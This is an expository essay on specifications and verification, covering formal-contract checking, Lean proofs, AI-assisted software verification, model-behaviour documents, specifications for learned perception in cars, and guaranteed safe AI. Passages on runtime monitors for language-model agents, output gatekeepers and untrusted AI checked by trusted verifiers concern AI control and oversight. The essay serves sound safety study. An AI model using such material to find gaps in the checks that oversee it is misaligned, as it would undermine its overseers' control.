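A user who cannot read a formal specification could ask a language model whether the specification matches the original request. But a prompt that begins with "sort a list" biases the model toward interpreting the specification as a description of sorting, so it may fail to detect a missing clause.

The claimcheck tool by Amster and colleagues uses two models. One translates the formal text into English without access to the request, and the other, called the judge, compares that translation with the request. In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract (a specification of what a method requires and guarantees) compares the result with a[0..a.Length − 1], which omits the last element instead. The first model describes the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the judge detects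 the contradiction.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal text. The formal texts are 362 Dafny contracts and 2,872 theorem statements written for Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which are programs that check formal proofs. The Dafny contracts include the 182 that pass verification despite their defects. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as a double negation. Without these, a judge could score well just by noticing edits.

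Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the percentage of defective pairs that it rejects. A method that accepted everything would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
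| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the request, the share of defects that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Much of claimcheck's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. On the Lean pairs, it wrongly rejected about 80 faithful statements, while the single model with the list wrongly rejected about 186. But claimcheck also missed more defects. It caught 88.4% of the 665 defective pairs and missed about 77, while the single model caught 95.9% and missed about 27. A team that reviews every warning by hand might prefer the single model, because a missed defect can do far more harm than a false alarm.

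The benefit also shrinks as the judge improves. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the score rose by 18.6 to 25.2 points over a single comparison without the list. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, it rose by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, and a single comparison with the list did about as well. These tests used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the better version might still help a strong judge.

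Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are short and that many of the defects are easy to spot. In Isabelle, 92% of the defective statements assert the opposite of the original. They also cite an earlier comparison in which translating back did worse than comparing directly. That comparison used Lean statements written by a model rather than damaged on purpose. Even a perfect judge could only show that the specification matches the written request, so both readings of "remove duplicates" may pass.

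### Proving the wrong theorem

Mathematicians face the same problem when they use proof assistants. Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the statement expresses the question they had in mind.

In 2025, an AI system produced a machine-checked proof for Erdős problem 124, from a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the proof settled an easier problem than the intended one. Problem 124 is about sets of whole-number bases, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every base d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set of bases, every large enough whole number is a sum of their powers, using each power of each base at most once.

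In the easy version, 1 counts as a power of every base. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 in increasing order are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Consider any power x in such a list. For each base d, let dᵉ be its first power that does not come before x, so dᵉ ≥ x. The powers of d that come before x add up to

(dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So if the powers before x can make every total up to their sum, including x as well makes it possible to reach every total up to the new sum. Every positive whole number can therefore be made this way.

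The harder version does not allow 1. The powers then begin 3, 4, 7, 9, and no combination makes 5 or 6. Solving it requires proving that such gaps eventually stop, which the short argument cannot do. The two problems differ only in whether the exponents start at 0 or 1, and Lean accepts either.

Even a famous theorem can become easy if someone misplaces a quantifier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that, for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Suppose the formal statement said instead that no a, b and c satisfy the equation for every such n at once. Dividing by cⁿ gives

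(a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ = 1.

Both fractions are below 1, so the left side shrinks as n grows. It therefore cannot equal 1 for both n = 3 and n = 4, which proves the altered statement in a few lines.

A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow the 13 million lines, but still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. The same was true in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), he released only Lean code because a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Number theorists still had to confirm that the final theorem in the code stated the Riemann hypothesis. BusinessToday's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*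 reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative reviewed the code and announced on 21 November that they were confident in the proof.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

Formal verification of ordinary software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported on a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

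РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how this worked. The libraries' developers already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to look for failures. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not fail under the stated conditions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines.

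Trying to prove these properties exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzz test is unlikely to try such a case, but a proof has to cover it if the specification does.

Fuzz testing also avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications, because the requirement not to crash applies to nearly all software. But a decompression library can run without crashing and still produce the wrong file.

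According to РБК-Україна, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The proofs cover single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor in a model of Linux. Compiling the same library for a different kind of processor produces different machine code, to which the proof does not directly apply.

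kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's 2026 post of the same title, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but the tests found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and the other was in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program needs to run.

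In complicated systems, the formal model can also differ from the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that cryptographically proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The tool exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers do not promise that all three match. They provide a visual guide for checking the Lean statements by hand.

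As language models take over writing proofs, people spend more of their time on the statements to be proved. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct's account of verifying a cryptographic protocol, reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Verifying a full protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), which describes how Microsoft researchers used AI agents to verify algorithms, also calls reviewing specifications "a key challenge".

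### Documents that describe how a model should behave

Developers of language models also write specifications in ordinary English. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company's models should behave, including how to weigh conflicting principles. No verifier can check a model against such a document, because nobody has a formal definition of "helpful" or "harmful". People and other language models have to judge whether a reply complies.

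Lahiri's two measures still apply loosely. A document is unsound if it forbids replies that its writers would want, and incomplete if it permits replies that they would reject. Suppose a document requires a model to respect users' choices without lecturing them, and to warn them about serious risks. If a user who has decided to fast for ten days asks for a schedule, a reply without a warning breaks the second rule, and a reply with one may break the first. Unless the document ranks the rules or explains what counts as lecturing, it may forbid every useful reply.

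In 2025, researchers stress-tested such documents with scenarios that force a model to choose between principles, and found contradictions. The method resembles TiCoder's search for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. If models that follow the same document give different replies, the document may be ambiguous or one of the models may have learned it badly, and someone has to read the relevant passage to find out which.

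Comparing judges can help locate the ambiguity, but a raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each approve 80% of replies and agree on 80% of them. If they made their choices independently, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% anyway. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

(0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Such a low figure means that "complies with the document" is not yet a reliable criterion. A high figure would show that the judges read the document in the same way, though they could all be reading it differently from its writers.

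People can read such a document and dispute its wording, as they can with a rubric, but they need common sense to interpret it, just as they do with Smith's refrigerator contract. A rule against "unnecessary" warnings can work well if judges agree about ordinary cases, even though nobody could turn it into a formula.

### Does formalisation gain anything?

Every check in this section relies on another criterion. Tests need correct outputs, claimcheck needs a clear request, and a proof of equivalence needs a trusted reference. If checking each of these requires yet another criterion, the process never ends, and formalising a requirement might only move the uncertainty from the program to its specification.

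This objection is serious when the specification is as hard to judge as the program. A mistake can go unnoticed in a thousand lines of Lean definitions as easily as in a thousand lines of code. A specification and its tests can also share a mistake, especially if the same person or language model wrote both. Even a good specification covers only what its writers thought of, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

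But the regress can end without a final criterion, because people can judge some cases directly. The TiCoder user could reject [2, 2] without a theory of common elements. She might have been wrong, but judging that case is much easier than judging whether a whole program is correct. Formalisation is useful when it replaces a hard judgement with easier ones. For Fermat's theorem, people can check a short statement and its definitions instead of 13 million lines. Succinct found that checking Claude's formal statements, though laborious, was much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

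Writing down a criterion can also help people find mistakes in a program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs in four software projects. Each bug violated an invariant, a rule the program was supposed to obey. When Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rules from the code, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and eight by writing informal proofs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and all 21 by proof. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because a relevant rule narrows the model's search and the researchers already knew about the bugs, whereas developers who write rules in advance do not know which one their program will break.

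Even before any code exists, people can find the errors that Smith expected them to discover while attempting a proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes an example from a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. The engineers found flaws in the design by building a formal model of it, but they warn that bugs can remain despite a proof about the model if the code differs from it. For another part of the system, they proved properties of the code itself and found a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

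The regress argument therefore shows that no specification can be used to prove its own correctness. Still, a specification that has held up when tested independently, translated back into English and compared with a user's judgement of difficult cases deserves more trust than one nobody has examined. These checks help less with recognising pedestrians, because people have no short statement to review instead of the network.

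## How can a learned system be relied on without a complete specification?

Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian", but people still have to decide whether a car that detects pedestrians with a neural network may use public roads. Engineers write requirements for the whole car, limit where it may drive, monitor it while it runs, and assemble the evidence into an argument that others can examine. All of these methods rely on partial specifications.

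### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues argue that engineers may not need a formal specification for the learned component if they can write one for the system that contains it. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, applies the idea to an automatic emergency brake, where a network looks for obstacles and a controller decides when to brake. In temporal logic, the requirement is

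G (dist(car, object) > Δ),

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. The network's inputs and outputs do not appear in the formula.

Engineers can use this requirement to work out what the network must do. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s², and takes half a second to start braking after the camera records an obstacle. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking. The network must detect a stationary obstacle at least 35 metres away for the car to stop in time. If Δ is 2 metres, the detection distance must be more than 37 metres.

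If the camera takes ten images a second and an obstacle comes into view at 60 metres, the car gets 12 images of it, at 60, 58 and so on down to 38 metres, while it can still stop in time. The network needs to detect the obstacle in only one of these images. If it missed obstacles in 10% of single images and its misses were independent, it would miss all 12 only once in 10¹² approaches. But a network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at 60 metres may well miss her at 58 metres too, so testers should count the approaches in which the network detects the obstacle in time, rather than the images it labels correctly.

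The score the network needs depends on how people use the car. Suppose the network misses the obstacle in one of every thousand approaches. If a human driver does most of the braking and the system has to step in once every 10,000 hours, it will miss an obstacle about once in 10 million hours. A driverless car that has to brake for something every minute would miss one about every 17 hours. By the rule of three, testers can support the one-in-a-thousand figure with 3,000 representative approaches and no misses.

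A parked car also satisfies the distance requirement, so engineers need a second requirement that limits unnecessary braking. The camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If the network reports an obstacle that isn't there in 0.1% of them, the car could brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. Waiting for three detections in a row would prevent most isolated false alarms, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay and 4 metres to the required distance.

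Engineers also have to decide what counts as an object. A car that followed the requirement literally would brake for a drifting plastic bag. If engineers exempt things that are safe to hit, the car has to tell a bag from a small animal, and nobody can write a formula for that judgement either. The task is still easier than defining "pedestrian", because the car should brake whether the object is a person, a cow or a concrete block, and radar can detect many solid objects without recognising them.

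Seshia and colleagues claim only that specifying the whole system is easier in many, if not most, cases. It is easier for braking because sensors can measure distance. For a system that answers medical questions, the corresponding requirement would be about patients' health, which depends on much more than the answers and may take years to observe.

### Which of the network's mistakes matter

Engineers can also use the requirement for the whole car to separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Seshia describes a method that first replaces the network with a simpler function, then looks for the network's mistakes in situations where they could affect the car's safety. To find those situations, engineers could, for example, simulate each one twice, once with a detector that is always right and once with a detector that is always wrong.

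If the car stays safe in both simulations, the network's answer does not matter. At 5 m/s the car needs only about 6 metres to stop with 2 metres to spare, so it can miss an obstacle at 20 metres and still have time to detect it. If the car crashes in both, as it would if it were travelling at 20 m/s and somebody stepped out 15 metres ahead, a better detector would not help. The engineers can then concentrate on situations where the two simulations end differently. In tests of the image network Inception-v3, Seshia and his collaborators found one misclassification that was of no concern and another that was a real hazard.

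A yes-or-no requirement gives a search program little guidance, because a run that barely avoids a collision passes just like one that stays far away. Engineers can instead record the smallest value of dist − Δ during each run, where Δ is the minimum allowed distance. If Δ is 2 metres, a closest approach of 2.3 metres gives 0.3, and one of 1.6 metres gives −0.4, which is a violation. The program can then vary the simulated conditions to lower this number until it finds a violation.

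To test conditions that occur on real roads, engineers can describe a range of scenes, such as streets with a badly parked car, in a language called Scenic. They then use a toolkit called VerifAI to search those scenes for violations and collect counterexamples for retraining. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, also recommend tests relevant to the system's use. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. However, a simulated search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, and the racing car's original model did not include missing laser beams.

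### Where the car may drive

The braking calculation holds only for certain roads. An operating domain is a statement of the conditions in which developers claim that a system works, such as dry roads in daylight. The car can stop in time at speed v if

v²/(2a) + 0.5v + Δ < the distance at which the network detects the obstacle,

where a is the braking rate. The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this in four conditions, with Δ at 2 metres.

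| Road | Braking rate | Detection distance | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear view | 8 m/s² | just over 37 m | 20 m/s |
| Wet, clear view | 4 m/s² | just over 37 m | 14.8 m/s |
| Dry, people may step out from behind parked cars | 8 m/s² | 15 m | 10.9 m/s |
| Wet, people may step out from behind parked cars | 4 m/s² | 15 m | 8.3 m/s |

Developers who limit the domain have less to show. They also make some of the domain assumptions in Jackson and Zave's scheme explicit, so other people can dispute them. One assumption behind the figures above, for example, is that obstacles stand still. If an oncoming driver does not slow down, no detection distance guarantees safety.

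Some conditions are much easier to state than others. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but it can't measure whether the street contains anything unlike its training data. Developers also need data that cover the whole domain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists better tools for specifying and collecting such data as a research gap.

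### Monitors and fallbacks

Conditions change during a journey, so the car has to notice when it leaves its domain. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the requirement and that the system can check while it runs. Ideally, designers would assume as little as possible so that the system could operate in more places, but they may have to make stronger assumptions that the system can check. For example, the emergency brake needs enough grip to slow the car at 8 m/s². The car cannot measure that grip directly without braking hard, but it can check whether the road is dry. If engineers assume a dry road instead, the car will slow down unnecessarily on wet roads that have good grip.

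When an assumption fails, a simpler controller can take over. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify how the three behave together. As with a shield, they don't have to understand how the main controller makes its decisions.

The handover takes time. If the road becomes wet while the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car has to slow to a safe speed of 14.8 m/s. Slowing gently, at 2 m/s², takes 2.6 seconds and about 45 metres. The monitor therefore has to react before the road is fully wet. The backup also needs a safe action to take, such as stopping, which a delivery robot can usually do where it is but an aircraft cannot.

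No monitor can catch every mistake the network makes. If engineers had a monitor that recognised every missed pedestrian, they would use it as the detector. They can more easily check whether something is blocking the camera, or whether radar also detects an object ahead. These checks help most when they tend to fail in different situations from the network.

Developers also use monitors for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. It also discusses a study of transaction agents in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and the monitor might then block the purchase of a replacement, leaving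 the customer without a flight even though each decision may have followed the rules. A requirement for the whole task, such as "never leave the customer without a booking", would cover this case, but the monitor would have to judge the cancellation by what the agent could still do afterwards.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. The table shows a simplified case for the emergency brake and one way each part could be wrong.

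| Claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within 35 metres from 20 m/s on a dry road | Track tests | The test cars had new tyres |
| The network detects obstacles in time in all but one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without a miss | None of the approaches involved a wheelchair |
| The car slows down on wet roads | Tests of the monitor and backup controller | Ice can form without rain |
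| If the other claims hold, the car stays more than 2 metres from obstacles | The braking calculation | An obstacle may move towards the car |

Each part can also have a failure rate. If the network misses the obstacle in at most 0.1% of approaches, the brakes underperform in at most 0.01% and the monitor fails in at most 0.05%, then at least one of these failures occurs in at most 0.16% of approaches. This holds even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The case still depends on the table containing every important way to fail. No calculation can establish that, so reviewers have to look for missing rows.

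A centre for the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York publishes guidance on gathering such evidence for learned models. In the verification stage, as described by Ashmore and colleagues, engineers first turn the requirements into tests and mathematical properties. They need to know the application well enough to work out what the requirements leave implicit, and the technology well enough to know how such models tend to fail. They then run the tests and try to prove the properties.

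Ashmore and colleagues want the results to cover all the requirements and operating conditions, relate to the system's use, and make sense to the people who rely on them. They also want engineers to state any limitations and assumptions clearly. An engineer who reports "robust at radius 2/255" would therefore have to explain what that means for a driver. This stage starts from existing requirements, so it doesn't settle what counts as an obstacle.

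### What certification can cover

Regulated industries already have standards for ordinary software, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) examines why learned components are hard to certify. Their group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, points to the role of chance in learning and the reliance on data instead of instructions. A reviewer can compare an instruction with the requirement it implements, but usually can't do the same with a training photograph or a network weight.

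Delseny and colleagues list "specifiability" among seven main challenges, which also include data quality and robustness. Members of the group also worked on the "safety of the intended functionality" of cars, the subject of ISO 21448. This standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and a network might both work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

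The group considered only supervised learning on a fixed dataset, with training finished before the system enters service. It left out unsupervised, semi-supervised and reinforcement learning. Delseny and colleagues call this limited scope a reasonable first step towards certification.

The restriction makes the evidence easier to interpret. Testers can compare a supervised model's outputs with labels, and their results continue to apply as long as the model doesn't change. If developers retrained the brake's network every month, the results from the 3,000 approaches would apply only to the old version, even if the new one got the same test score. Developers can also freeze a policy after reinforcement learning, but its actions affect which situations it meets next, so a fixed set of test situations may not represent the ones it meets in use.

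### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a framework intended to give much stronger assurance for advanced AI. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* summarises its three parts as a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both. These correspond closely to the environment model E, the property Φ and the verifier that Seshia and colleagues described. But E may have to cover much more than a road, because a capable AI system could affect power grids, laboratories or financial markets.

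Ammann suggests that the specification limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing, rather than rule out all harm. Suppose a storm gives a power grid a 5% chance of a blackout, and an AI system proposes a plan that would cut that chance to 1.5%. An absolute limit of 1% would block the plan even though it makes a blackout less likely, while a relative limit would allow it. People would still have to define "doing nothing", since human operators would normally respond to a storm in some way.

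The world model also has to represent uncertainty. If nobody knows how an old power line will perform in high wind, the model might give the plan's blackout risk as a range from 1% to 7%. A cautious verifier would use 7% and reject the plan. Better data about the line could narrow the range, so whether the plan is accepted depends on what people have measured as well as on the plan itself.

Finding a barrier certificate can be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier, so engineers could have an untrusted AI system search for the certificate and a small, trusted program check it. Anyone who uses the result still has to trust the world model and the specification, which Ammann expects to become the main things to audit.

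### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but he objects to three arguments for relying on it to make AI safe.

He argues that even models with a few billion weights are far too large for current tools to verify usefully, and that proofs which ignore rounding are irrelevant to the programs people run. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was far smaller, which supports his claim about size. His claim about rounding is too sweeping, because some verifiers account for it. Developers can also check a model's output instead of verifying the model itself. If a language model writes a program and a proof about it, the verifier needs to examine only the program and the proof.

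Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, which applies even then, is that a proof relative to a world model still leaves somebody to show that the model matches the world closely enough. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather people spent the time identifying specific threats and asking how each could happen.

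Even a correct theory of biology would not be enough to make a prediction, which also requires measurements of the particular body or environment. A proof about a machine's design would not show that the factory built the machine to that design. Ammann acknowledges a similar problem, writing that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in front of them.

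One option is to design new machines that are easy to verify, rather than try to verify every existing one, and to prove narrower properties. For example, engineers might prove that a synthesiser never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof requires a model of the machine and an exact list, but no simulation of the human body. This property is much weaker than "safe for humans" because it does not cover unlisted harmful sequences.

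HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is evidence that narrow guarantees can hold outside a proof assistant. In the programme, which Ammann cites, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs concerned software security, where engineers can describe the relevant behaviour exactly, and did not establish that the helicopter would never crash.

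It is harder to prove that a program will do no harm elsewhere. A proof might establish that the program sends only valid requests to other computers, but a valid request could trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server. The verifier could rule this out only if its world model included that server's code. Designing one's own system for verification doesn't solve this, so this approach works better for protecting a system from attack than for showing that it cannot harm anything else.

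The third argument that Hatfield-Dodds rejects is that AI could write verified tools to replace generally capable AI. He likes the idea of verified tools but expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks. He also points out that someone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A proof that the tool meets its specification would not prevent this.

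### ARIA's change of course

The UK research agency ARIA funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned strand of machine learning research. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

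Ammann, who was the director by May 2026, writes in the programme's revised plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The tools may later help with control systems and scientific models, but Ammann lists how quickly this will happen as an open question. In a separate ranking of research needs, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) places formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and acknowledges that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

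The plan also includes research on how people arrive at specifications. Experts may know things they have never written down, and people affected by a system may disagree about which risks are acceptable. For example, a hospital might want a stricter limit on power grid blackouts than a factory that would have to pay for it.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says that Keystone, a cybersecurity project involving researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, builds on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The paper identifies inference, the process of running a trained language model, as an appealing target for verification because it has a clean specification. The model's weights and the preceding text determine a mathematical function for computing the next token, and engineers can try to prove that software heavily optimised for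 speed computes the same function. Such a proof would not show whether the model gives good advice.
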